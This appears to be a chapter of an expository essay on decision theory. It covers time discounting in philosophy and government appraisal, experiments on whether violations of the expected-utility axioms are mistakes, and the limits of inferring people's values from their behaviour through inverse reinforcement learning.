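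A constant discount rate may be sensible for money. A pound invested at 5% a year would grow to £39 billion in 500 years, if such an investment were available. But if we discount utility at the same rate, we should let billions of people suffer in 500 years to spare one person the same suffering today. We therefore need to separate the reasons for discounting utility from the reasons for discounting only money.

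### Discounting without caring less

Suppose a charity can bring clean water to 100 families this year, or invest its money at 5% and help 105 families next year. It should refuse a project that would help 103 families next year with the same money, because investing would help more. It therefore discounts next year's results by 5%, although it thinks next year's families matter just as much. It might discount further if a war could prevent it from helping anyone next year, or if the families are getting richer and will need its help less.

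None of this is pure time preference, which means giving utility less weight merely because it comes later.

The Ramsey rule combines pure time preference and growing wealth into a discount rate for money of δ + μg. Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and μ is the percentage by which the utility of an extra pound falls when consumption rises by 1%. After t years, people consume exp(gt) times as much, so an extra pound adds exp(−μgt) times as much utility as it would now. Multiplying by exp(−δt) for pure time preference makes that pound worth exp(−(δ + μg)t) times as much as a pound today.

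HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which gives British officials guidance on appraising public projects, adds a term L for the risk of catastrophe. It puts δ at 0.5%, L at 1%, μ at 1 and g at 2%, so the rate is

0.5% + 1.0% + 1.0 × 2.0% = 3.5%.

Most of the headline rate comes from growth, and only a seventh comes from pure time preference. If consumption grows at 2% a year, it doubles in about 35 years, and with μ = 1 an extra pound then adds half as much utility. HM Treasury discounts health at 1.5%, leaving out growth because an extra year of life isn't worth less to someone richer.

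Investment returns don't appear in the formula. Ramsey was working out how much a society should save, and his answer implies that it should save more until the return on investment falls to δ + μg. The return equals δ + μg only if the society already saves the right amount.

### The case against pure time preference

Sidgwick thought a person should care equally about all parts of her own life, and he applied the same principle to everyone's happiness. Ramsey agreed, and wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

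The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that people defend discounting by citing things that only roughly correlate with time. If we care less about distant effects because they are uncertain, we should discount uncertain effects, whenever they occur. We can be fairly sure that some nuclear waste will still be dangerous in 1,000 years, so uncertainty gives us little reason to ignore it. Parfit also noted that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years (the figure is about 37 billion).

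The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar case in 2008. He said it seemed like pure discrimination to treat one poor family's clean water as 5% more important than a similar family's because it comes a year earlier. He also applied the discount rate to the past. The authorities in Rome burned the philosopher Giordano Bruno at the stake in 1600. If a person's importance falls by 5% with each year of delay, saving Bruno was worth more than saving 1.2 billion people in 2008 (1/0.95⁴⁰⁸). Dividing by 1.05 each year instead gives about 440 million. Yudkowsky first gave the figure as about 12 billion, but a reader noticed the extra digit.

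A discounter could reply that she cares less about whatever is distant from her in time, past or future, so Bruno counts for almost nothing. Her weights would then peak at the present, and the peak would move as time passed. This would never reverse one of her choices, because she can't change the past. One of Yudkowsky's readers observed that we could still do some of what dead people wanted, such as remembering them, and mostly don't. But the discounter then has to accept that someone in 1600 with the same attitude would have been right, by that person's own values, to sacrifice a billion people living now, including her.

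The example depends heavily on the rate. At HM Treasury's 0.5% for pure time preference, one person in 1600 would count for about eight people in 2008, which may still be unfair but is no longer absurd.

### The case for it

Even if people do have pure time preference, that is a weak reason to model their values with a constant discount rate over centuries. The experiments in the previous section mostly measured how people discount money, or how impatient they are about the next few days. They hardly show that anybody discounts utility at a constant rate over such long periods. Preferring one's own pleasures sooner is also different from thinking that people born later matter less.

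The economist Kenneth Arrow defended pure time preference by arguing that impartiality requires too much sacrifice. Suppose investments always return 5%. Under the Ramsey rule, consumption should grow at (5% − δ)/μ, where δ is the rate of pure time preference, and to achieve this a society must save a fraction (5% − δ)/(5% × μ) of its income. If δ is 0 and μ is 1.5, it has to save two-thirds of its income. If δ is 2%, it has to save 40%. Parfit replied to arguments of this kind that there may be a limit to the sacrifices morality can require of us, but that this doesn't mean the people who would benefit matter less.

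A more technical defence of discounting is that it lets us compare endless futures. If every generation has the same positive utility, the undiscounted total is infinite. It is still infinite if every generation has twice that utility, so we can't use the totals to show that the second future is better. With a constant positive discount rate, both totals are finite and the second is twice the first. As we saw, Koopmans derived impatience from his axioms for endless sequences without assuming it.

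We might hope to rank endless futures impartially without adding up utilities. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1965 how difficult this is. Suppose we require that:

- making one generation better off and none worse off is always an improvement;
- swapping the utilities of two generations makes no difference.

No complete, transitive and continuous ranking satisfies both requirements. Continuous means roughly that tiny changes in everybody's utility can't suddenly reverse the ranking. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no utility function, even a discontinuous one, satisfies both.

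Their proof matches each generation with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every fraction once. For any real number s between 0 and 1, let F(s) be the future in which the generations with fractions below s have good lives and the others have bad ones. Let F⁺(s) be the same future with one more good generation. F⁺(s) is better than F(s), so there is a gap between their utilities.

If t is a number larger than s, F(t) has infinitely many good generations that F(s) lacks. We can swap two generations in F⁺(s), if necessary, so that its extra good generation is one of these. The swap doesn't change the utility of F⁺(s), and F(t) is better than the result, so the gap for s lies entirely below the gap for t. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore has its own separate gap, and each gap contains a fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such utility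 function exists.

Someone who accepts both requirements can still rank many futures, for example by preferring the one whose running total eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. But suppose one future gives successive generations 3, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, and another gives each of them 2. The lead changes with every generation, so this rule doesn't rank the two futures. That person's preferences are then incomplete, but if Thornley is right, that needn't be irrational.

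This is a weak argument for any particular discount rate, because a rate of one in a billion would make the totals finite too. We may not need pure time preference at all. If humanity has a constant 1% chance of dying out each year, it can expect to last about 100 years, so the expected total is already finite. But this requires us to know the risk. In Sozou's model of an unknown hazard rate, the chance of surviving falls as 1/(1 + kt), which is too slow to keep the total finite.

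### Discounting against expansion

A constant discount rate can make even the colonisation of a galaxy unimportant after a while. In *Rationalists don't care about the future* (2011), Phil Goetz imagined people spreading from the centre of the Milky Way at the speed of light, with utility each year proportional to the number of stars they have reached. He treated the galaxy as a flat disc, so they have reached about 120t² stars after t years. He based his discount rate on investments, which he assumed double in value every ten years, so the weight of utility halves over the same period.

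Discounting eventually outweighs the growth in the number of stars. Between year 100 and year 200, the number of stars quadruples, but the weight of each falls by a factor of 1,024. Discounting would also eventually outweigh the growth if the number of stars grew as t³, or as any other fixed power of t.

Goetz claimed that everything after the first ten years accounts for only 3.3% of the total, but he had the figures the wrong way round. If a = (ln 2)/10 ≈ 0.0693 and we leave out the factor of 120, the total is

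∫ t² exp(−at) dt = 2/a³ ≈ 6,006,

where t runs from 0 to infinity. The share that comes after year T is

exp(−aT) × (1 + aT + (aT)²/2).

For T = 10, the value of everything after the first decade is 0.967 of the total, or about 5,805 out of 6,006. Goetz mistook 5,805 for the value of the first decade.

| Period | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| First 10 years | 3.3% |
| After year 10 | 96.7% |
| After year 50 | 33% |
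| After year 100 | 3.1% |
| After year 200 | 0.01% |

His broader conclusion still holds, but over centuries rather than a decade. He also considered people who live and discount 100 times faster. He was right that, for them, the first ten years contain almost all the value.

Goetz's model doesn't support his inference that a discounter needn't even consider expanding beyond our planet. Keeping a single star forever would be worth 1/a, or about 14, while expanding would be worth 120 × 6,006, or about 720,000. Someone with these values should expand to other stars quickly, but care little about what happens there after 200 years.

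The higher the discount rate, the sooner the future stops mattering. At 0.5% a year, if every year has equal value before discounting, everything after about the first 1,850 years makes up only 0.01% of the total discounted value. The distant future would keep its importance only if value grew exponentially, at least as fast as the discount rate. Goetz mentions two ways this might happen. A loophole in physics might allow exponential expansion, or knowledge might raise the utility of each star exponentially forever.

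### Which assumption should we give up?

Goetz takes seriously the option of accepting this conclusion, because many people claim to care about the distant future but few act as if they do. He argues that when our instincts disagree with a utility calculation, the instincts are usually wrong. But von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences. If a woman would, after thinking it over, give up a small comfort now to save a million people in 500 years, a utility function that implies otherwise doesn't describe her preferences. We could call her instincts mistaken only if we had an independent reason to think she discounts at a constant rate.

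Non-exponential discounting is consistent for someone with fixed weights for calendar dates, although Goetz objects that it never is. The larger problem is that it may give the distant future too much weight. If we multiply t² by hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + kt), the product keeps growing, so each century counts for more than the one before for as long as the expansion continues. The present then hardly matters, which Goetz also considers a problem.

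Suppose we give up pure time preference but still allow for a constant 1% annual risk of extinction. The arithmetic is the same as before, and everything after about year 1,400 contributes only 0.01% of the expected total. But while someone with a strong pure time preference has little reason to prevent a disaster in 500 years, someone who discounts only for risk has a strong reason to reduce the risk of extinction, because doing so makes the whole later future more likely.

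Goetz's discount rate seems the easiest assumption to reject, because he took it from the market. A reader of his essay pointed out that investors with opposite values can behave in the same way. Suppose a woman wants to build a school in her home town in 2100 and cares about nothing else. If she can earn 5% in the market, she will turn down an investment that returns 3%, and will treat £100 now as worth £105 next year. An impatient neighbour who discounts his own pleasures at 5% would make the same trades. We can't tell from their investments that she doesn't discount the school at all.

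### What governments do

Governments have to choose a rate even though philosophers and economists disagree about it. Britain based its rate on the returns money would earn in the private sector until 2003, when HM Treasury switched to the Ramsey rule. The Treasury lowers the rate for later years because nobody knows the right values of δ, μ and g that far ahead, and averaging over possible rates gives a falling one. Until autumn 2026, officials used the schedule we saw earlier, in which the rate first falls after 30 years, from 3.5% to 3%.

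A schedule like this can reverse decisions if officials restart it at each new appraisal. Suppose they must choose between £1 million of benefits in 40 years and £1.35 million in 50 years. Both dates fall in the 3% period, so the later benefits must be at least 34% larger to justify the extra ten years, and officials choose them. Twenty years on, the delays are 20 and 30 years and the rate is 3.5%. The later benefits would then have to be at least 41% larger, so officials would choose the earlier ones.

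The constant American rate of 2% that Webb cites comes from guidance that the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2023. That guidance was no longer in force when he wrote in April 2026. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* confirms that the office did so in February 2025. Under the 2003 version, agencies are to use constant rates of both 3% and 7%.

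The 2023 rate wasn't constant over the long run either. It was 2% for effects up to 2079, then fell gradually to 1.1% for effects from 2164. Each rate was tied to the calendar year in which an effect occurs, so the rates wouldn't have caused reversals like the British ones if they had stayed the same. But the office planned to update them every three years.

The University of York (2026) reports that Britain has also changed its rates, cutting the headline rate to 3%. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for HM Treasury, recommended 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. They kept δ at 0.5%, lowered g to 1.5%, raised μ to 1.25, and subtracted 0.5 percentage points because the possibility of a severe economic disaster makes saving more valuable. The Ramsey rule then gives 1.875%. They rounded this up to 2% after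 comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidelines, and added 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical project.

The table shows how much 1 million of benefits in 100 years, in pounds or dollars, is worth today under these rates.

| Rate or schedule | Value today |
|---|---|
| United States, 7% | 1,200 |
| United States, 3% | 52,000 |
| Constant 2% | 138,000 |
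| Britain before autumn 2026 | 51,000 |
| The same, without pure time preference | 77,000 |
| Freeman and Groom's recommendation | 78,000 |

Before the change, HM Treasury required officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference for projects lasting more than 50 years. It was following the economist Nicholas Stern, who concluded in his 2006 review of climate change that pure time preference was not ethically defensible where a policy irreversibly transferred significant wealth from the future to the present. Freeman and Groom acknowledged that some views of welfare require δ to be zero, and that good evidence about society's preferences is scarce. They kept it at 0.5% on the basis of the best available evidence and expert opinion, but recommended dropping the second calculation. Officials would instead publish the undiscounted benefits for each period, so that people could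 debate fairness between generations separately. Freeman and Groom recommended no discount rate for effects more than 125 years away, and asked officials to analyse the effects on welfare directly.

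## Are the departures mistakes, or part of what people value?

Suppose a financial adviser notices that his client pays £50 for a 1% chance of winning £1,000. If she pays so much because she misjudges how small 1% is, he should keep her away from these gambles, which lose her £40 each on average. If she understands the odds and enjoys a week of hoping, he should let her have a ticket now and then. Her choice looks the same in both cases, so he can't tell from it whether he should correct a mistake or respect a value. Even a complete record of her choices wouldn't settle the matter, as we will see later.

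Some departures obviously don't reflect what people value. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of offering someone £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. She only has to say "181 and 457", but almost everyone would fail. Nobody would infer that she doesn't want the £100, because we know what she was trying to do. This is harder to know when someone chooses between gambles. One way to find out is to explain the axiom she has violated and see whether she changes her mind.

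### Arguing with people about independence

The best-known person to change his mind was the statistician Leonard Savage. In May 1952 he presented his own axioms for expected utility at a symposium in Paris, and Allais asked him over lunch to choose between some gambles. In terms of our earlier table, Savage preferred A to B and D to C, which violated one of his axioms. He later looked at the gambles in a different way, came to prefer C to D, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

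Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, defend this as coherent reasoning, but they doubt that it helps anyone who wants to correct other people's preferences. The axiom implies only that Savage had to change something. He could have satisfied it just as well by keeping D and giving up A. We can't identify which preference was the mistake from the inconsistency alone, because we also need to know what went wrong in his thinking when he formed it.

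In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices with imaginary prizes. Those who violated independence then read an argument for it, and the rest read an argument for Allais's choices. When everyone chose again, 17 chose as Allais had predicted. In a second experiment, different people rated the two arguments before making any choices. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but then mostly chose in line with expected utility.

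A recent repetition of the first experiment used 147 people and real money. 87 of them satisfied independence before reading an argument and 86 did afterwards, but many individuals switched between satisfying and violating it. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it, and Allais's persuaded 31 of 87. Before the arguments, violations in Allais's direction were about as common as those in the opposite direction. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations were in Allais's direction. People seem to have kept or adopted the kind of violation that had an argument behind it, and given up the other kind. This is some evidence that the Allais pattern isn't just carelessness, although the opposite pattern was at a disadvantage because the experimenters offered no argument for it.

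### Letting people choose their own rules

People in these experiments were given an argument from an authority, and may have gone along with it to be polite. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead showed people a conflict between two of their own decisions. In the first stage, 110 people, mostly students, decided which of several rules they wanted to make choices for them. Six of these were standard axioms, including transitivity and independence. If someone adopted transitivity, chose gamble A over B and chose B over C, the experimenters would choose A over C for her. If she didn't adopt it, she would choose between A and C herself. Since any of these decisions might determine her payment, she had a reason to adopt only the rules she agreed with.

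The experimenters also offered the opposite of each axiom, to check that people weren't just agreeing with everything. For someone who prefers A to B and B to C, the opposite of transitivity would be to choose C over A. On average, about 85% of people adopted each axiom and about 10% adopted each opposite.

In the second stage, people chose between gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to provoke violations. Those who had adopted an axiom violated it about as often as those who hadn't. In the last stage, people saw each conflict between their rules and their choices side by side. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do neither. The table shows what they did. The rows don't quite add up to 100%, mainly because some people made other changes.

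| Rule in conflict with choices | Left both | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Transitivity | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| The six opposites | 33% | 35% | 20% |

People usually treated violations of transitivity as mistakes, but they were much less willing to revise violations of independence. This reluctance isn't good evidence that they valued those choices, since someone may leave a violation unrevised because she is tired or didn't follow the explanation. People also left unrevised 49% of their violations of another axiom, which requires a person to choose one gamble over another if, for every prize, it gives her a better chance of winning at least that much. It is hard to think of a reason to violate this axiom, and people adopted it more often than any of the other five.

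Changing a choice isn't conclusive evidence of a mistake either. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test of independence online with 500 people. When people's choices conflicted with independence, they changed them to fit it 31% of the time. They changed choices just as often to fit the opposite rule, which nobody has a reason to follow. People who scored above average on a test of careful thinking were about as likely to drop independence (30%) as to change their choices (27%), while those below average were twice as likely to change their choices.

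*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) identifies only a handful of experiments that tested whether violations of the axioms are mistakes. Their results support treating cyclic choices as mistakes, but don't settle whether violations of independence are mistakes too.

### Paying to bind a later self

In choices over time, some people take steps to prevent a later choice, which shows that they regard it as a mistake. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 clients of a bank in the Philippines a savings account that they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so someone who trusted herself to follow her plans had little reason to want it, but 202 clients (28%) opened one. Women whose answers to an earlier survey suggested present bias were more likely to do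 so. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in a comparison group.

A locked account also keeps money from relatives who might ask for it, so not everyone who opened one was necessarily worried about their own later choices. And people don't always want the commitments they accept. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer, Mark Stehr and colleagues offered people some contracts that penalised going to the gym too little and others that penalised going too often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less.

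Even when someone sincerely wants to bind her later self, we need a reason to favour her earlier preference over her later one. Suppose a woman has a β of 0.8, so she gives everything after the present 80% of its normal weight. Staying out late would give her 10 units of utility tonight and reduce her utility by 11 tomorrow. Yesterday both days were in the future, so staying out was worth 0.8 × (10 − 11) = −0.8 to her and she planned an early night. Tonight it is worth 10 − 0.8 × 11 = 1.2, so she stays out.

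Economists who use this model often judge her welfare by the planner's weights. One reason is that the planner treats tonight and tomorrow alike. Another is that the woman held the planner's view on every earlier day. But the planner treats the two days alike only because both are still ahead of her, and she may underestimate how much she will enjoy the party. Counting the days on which she holds each view doesn't help much, because her later judgment may depend on when we ask. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan, in *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), found that people regretted recent indulgence more than recent diligence, but that over the years they came to regret the pleasures they had missed.

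The planner has a much stronger claim if the woman agrees with her while she is being tempted. A smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing he didn't want it is failing to act on a considered view he still holds. Someone who stays out late and thinks her earlier plan was dull has changed her mind. The present-bias model correctly describes the conflict between her plan and her later choice, but gives no reason to call either one the mistake.

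### Risk without risk, and delay without delay

Some departures may result from difficult arithmetic rather than from values or lapses of will. The economist Ryan Oprea tested this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). He asked people to value gambles described as 100 boxes of money, one of which would be opened at random. For example, 10 boxes might contain $25 each and the other 90 nothing. He also asked people to value a "mirror" of each gamble, which had the same boxes but paid the average of all 100. In this example, the mirror was worth exactly $2.50 and involved no risk.

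People overvalued mirrors like this one and undervalued mirrors in which most of the boxes were full. Prospect theory explains this pattern in gambles by decision weights, but the pattern was often as strong for mirrors. People who showed it more strongly in one task also tended to show it more strongly in the other. Attitudes to risk can't explain the pattern for mirrors, because a mirror's payment is guaranteed. Oprea concluded that much of the evidence for prospect theory comes from mistakes people make when a problem is complex.

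In a critical comment published in 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu pointed out that about three-quarters of the participants had answered at least one question about the instructions wrongly. Those who made no errors valued the mirrors roughly correctly, but still showed prospect theory's pattern for gambles. Many of the others may have mistaken the mirrors for gambles. If so, they were answering the same question twice, which would also explain why the same people showed the pattern in both tasks.

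The critics also objected to Oprea's use of averages. Suppose 80% of people correctly value a mirror at $2.50, and the other 20% pick a figure at random between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the overall average is 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50. For a mirror worth $22.50, the same calculation gives $20.50. The averages make it look as if people overvalue the first mirror and undervalue the second, although most people value both correctly and the medians are right.

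Oprea stood by his interpretation. He argued that if people make mistakes because adding up boxes is hard, those who misunderstand the instructions probably also struggle with the sums, so excluding them removes much of the effect. This is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why people who understood the instructions still showed the pattern for gambles. Complexity probably accounts for some of the distortion in how people value gambles, and some seems to be a response to risk.

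Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Oprea used the same idea to study delay in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023). They asked people to value an immediate payment that shrank by a fixed proportion a given number of times, instead of a delayed payment. The correct values follow an exponential, but people's answers followed a hyperbolic pattern. Those who made larger errors also departed further from exponential discounting when the delays were real.

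For example, suppose $50 shrinks by 4% at each step, and someone who can't calculate the result exactly moves each answer a fifth of the way towards $25.

| Steps | Correct value | Her answer | Rate per step implied by her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48.00 | $43.40 | 13.2% |
| 12 | $30.64 | $29.51 | 4.3% |
| 48 | $7.05 | $10.64 | 3.2% |

Her implied discount rate falls steeply, even though she is trying to apply a constant one. If people treat real delays this way, the falling rates in surveys don't show that they place special value on the near future. But difficulty with compound interest doesn't explain why some people lock up their savings, or why people who have agreed to a tedious task want to do less of it when the day comes.

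### Reasons to care about certainty

Allais thought his choices were reasonable as well as common. Few people at the Paris symposium defended expected utility as a description of behaviour, and the dispute was mostly about how a rational person should choose. He thought rationality required only a consistent ranking, the use of known probabilities, and never preferring a gamble with worse chances all round, and independence doesn't follow from these requirements.

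Allais gave two reasons for violating the independence axiom. A very prudent person may care a great deal about being certain of a fortune, and only option A offers that certainty. He also thought people should evaluate the chances in a gamble together, because an 11% chance of 100 million francs is worth something different to a person when the other 89% also brings her 100 million than when it brings her nothing.

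Buchak made this position precise in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In expected utility theory, a person can decide how much she values each outcome, but she must weight each possible improvement by its probability. Buchak lets her choose that weight too. To value a gamble, we start with the utility of the worst outcome. For each step up, we add the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function that describes her attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², she gives unlikely improvements less weight than expected utility theory does.

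Take a woman with r(p) = p², and suppose that her utilities for 0, 100 and 500 million francs are 0, 1 and 2. Option B gives her a 99% chance of at least 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million, so its value is

0 + 0.99² × (1 − 0) + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.0000 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
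| D | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

She therefore prefers A to B and D to C. No utility function produces both preferences if she maximises expected utility. She understands the probabilities, but cares more about avoiding B's 1% chance of nothing than expected utility permits. Buchak argues that people can decide for themselves how much weight to give such a risk, just as they can decide how much they value money.

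The main objection to Buchak's theory is that Gustafsson's money pump for independence works on someone who follows the theory, unless she can keep to a plan. If it is reasonable for her to do so, her values are defensible even though the standard model can't represent them.

That doesn't help the adviser much. The theory allows r to take many shapes, including one that gives extra weight to small chances. So the woman who pays £50 for a 1% chance of £1,000 may have an unusual but reasonable attitude to risk, or she may have misjudged the odds.

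### How much can we put into the outcomes?

We could also defend Allais's choices without changing the theory by describing the outcomes differently. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain fortune, and she may regret it. Someone who chooses D and gets nothing would probably have got nothing anyway. If getting nothing is worse in the first case than in the second, the choices needn't violate independence.

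However, the regret may have to be very strong. If u(100) is 1 and u(500) is 2, as before, and winning nothing with regret has a utility of −x, then the expected utility of B is 1.09 − 0.01x. This is less than the utility of A only if x is more than 9, so the regret must be more than nine times as bad as winning 100 million francs is good. If u(500) is only 1.2, x only has to be more than 1. We could test this explanation by checking whether the same utilities fit her other choices.

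This method would excuse any choice if it had no limit. The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Gustafsson's rule for describing outcomes follows it. We may distinguish two outcomes only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. The parent who would toss a coin for the car passes this test, because it is reasonable to care about fairness. Someone who distinguishes "an apple when the alternative was a pear" from "an apple when the alternative was a plum" merely to avoid a cycle does not.

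Broome's limit gives the axioms content only if some preferences are irrational in themselves. Many economists and philosophers deny that any are, and think rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another. Broome argues that the axioms then rule out almost nothing, because if no preference between outcomes is irrational, nothing limits how outcomes can be redescribed.

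A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg shows how hard the limit can be to apply. An urn contains 100 red balls and 200 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win £1,000 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is green, but would also rather win if it is green or blue than if it is red or blue. If they care only about the money, the first choice implies that green is less likely than red, and the second implies that it is more likely. *Bounded Rationality* suggests that they may prefer known chances to unknown ones, and that this preference could be useful because it saves them from having to estimate probabilities.

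This may explain the choices, but it doesn't clearly make £1,000 won from a known chance a better outcome, since the money buys the same things whatever she knew about the urn. If she avoids unknown chances only to save effort, she is using a sensible shortcut, and would presumably want to drop it if someone else estimated the chances for her. If she would still avoid them, she may really care about knowing the odds, and it is less obvious that caring about them is a mistake.

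### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Many writers on this question assume that removing a person's mistakes would reveal her true preferences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea that governments should nudge people towards better choices, want to help people choose as they would with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Dietrich and colleagues note that many economists assume such choices would be consistent without saying much about the reasoning that would make them so.

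Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden attack this assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe in such an agent. In their example, a man called Joe takes cake in a cafeteria when it comes first in the display and fruit when the fruit comes first. Even if Joe had all of Thaler and Sunstein's advantages, so that he knew everything about cake, fruit and his own health, and knew that the display affected him, he might still find cake more appealing when he saw it first. He wouldn't have made any error of fact or logic. Self-control wouldn't settle the choice either, because it would only help him act on a decision he had already made.

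The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the people they criticised, replied that we don't need to believe in an inner rational agent to ask what someone would prefer if she weren't making a particular mistake. This seems the best answer. If someone offers $6 for a guaranteed payment of $2.50 because she has misread the instructions, we can explain them and let her choose again. We don't have to assume that her other preferences are consistent, or that a utility function would fit them all after the mistake was corrected.

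But this reply gives up the claim that correcting mistakes will leave us with a utility function. The adviser can tell his client that a 1% chance is smaller than she thinks, and stop buying tickets if she loses interest. If Joe knows all the facts and his choice still depends on the display, though, correcting mistakes won't tell us whether he prefers cake or fruit. He may have no preference between them that holds in both displays.

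## Can values be inferred from the behaviour of someone who does not maximise?

A computer program that plans journeys or recommends purchases for millions of people often has to infer what they want using only a record of what they did. Researchers call this value learning. The method they have studied most is inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

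Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two fields and finds that their mathematics has largely converged. Both usually assume the discounted utility model, with reward in place of utility and a constant discount factor, γ. Researchers often assume a value for γ instead of estimating it.

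The method can work well. In what Rawat and Rust believe is its largest published application, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes chosen with the resulting reward function were 16–24% better on the researchers' measure of quality. But drivers choose routes often and quickly learn if they have chosen badly, and few are tempted by a route they will later regret. We still need to know how well the method works when people depart from the model in the ways described above.

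### Allowing for noise

If a program assumed that people always take the best action, a single careless choice could rule out every sensible reward function. Most programs therefore use the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality. It gives the probability of each action a as

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b. Q(a) is the reward for taking a now plus the discounted value of continuing well afterwards. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect maximisation.

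Suppose a commuter takes the train on 88% of days and the bus on 12%. The formula implies that β times the difference in value between the train and the bus is the logarithm of 88/12, or about 2. The program can therefore estimate how much she prefers the train. If she had taken the train every day, the program could have inferred only that she preferred it.

Economists derive the same formula without assuming that she makes mistakes. They assume that part of each option's reward is hidden from the observer and changes from day to day, perhaps because she is carrying something heavy or wants to see a friend on the bus. If these hidden parts follow a particular bell-like distribution, someone who maximises every day will still appear to follow the Boltzmann formula. So we can't tell from a good fit whether the 12% of bus journeys were errors.

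Choices alone don't reveal β either. A value difference of 2 with β = 1 predicts the same behaviour as a difference of 1 with β = 2. This ambiguity is harmless for most purposes, since it only affects the scale of the rewards.

Another ambiguity will matter more. Suppose γ is 0.9, and we add 9 to the reward for walking into a café and subtract 10 from the reward for whatever she does next. The subtraction comes one step later, so it counts for 9 and the two changes cancel. Her ranking of plans stays the same, so we could not tell which rewards are right, however much we observed her. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the proof that adjustments of this kind, called potential shaping, are the only ambiguity left if we know γ, β and how the world responds to her actions.

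### Tea, coffee and the opposite of what he wants

All this assumes that we know how a person gets from rewards to actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we could infer without knowing this. They represent a person as a reward function paired with a decision procedure that turns any reward function into behaviour. The procedure includes all the person's biases and bad habits.

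Suppose a man always orders tea and never coffee. The table shows four pairs that would produce this behaviour.

| Decision procedure | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Takes whichever has the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes whichever has the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 1 |

A machine bringing him a drink should bring tea in the first case, coffee in the second and fourth, and either one in the third. Watching him for longer won't show which case is right. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the program already knows what he would do in every possible situation, and the problem remains, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some decision procedure would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

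The machine can't play safe either. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst it could do is bring him a drink worth −1 when he could have had one worth 1, a loss of 2. If it always brings tea, it risks this loss. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average when his preference is that strong, whichever drink he prefers. A theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann borrow from Tom Everitt and colleagues shows more generally that, whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

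Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that produces the man's behaviour also describes that behaviour, because applying the procedure to the rewards gives what he does. So no such pair can be much simpler than the shortest description of the behaviour.

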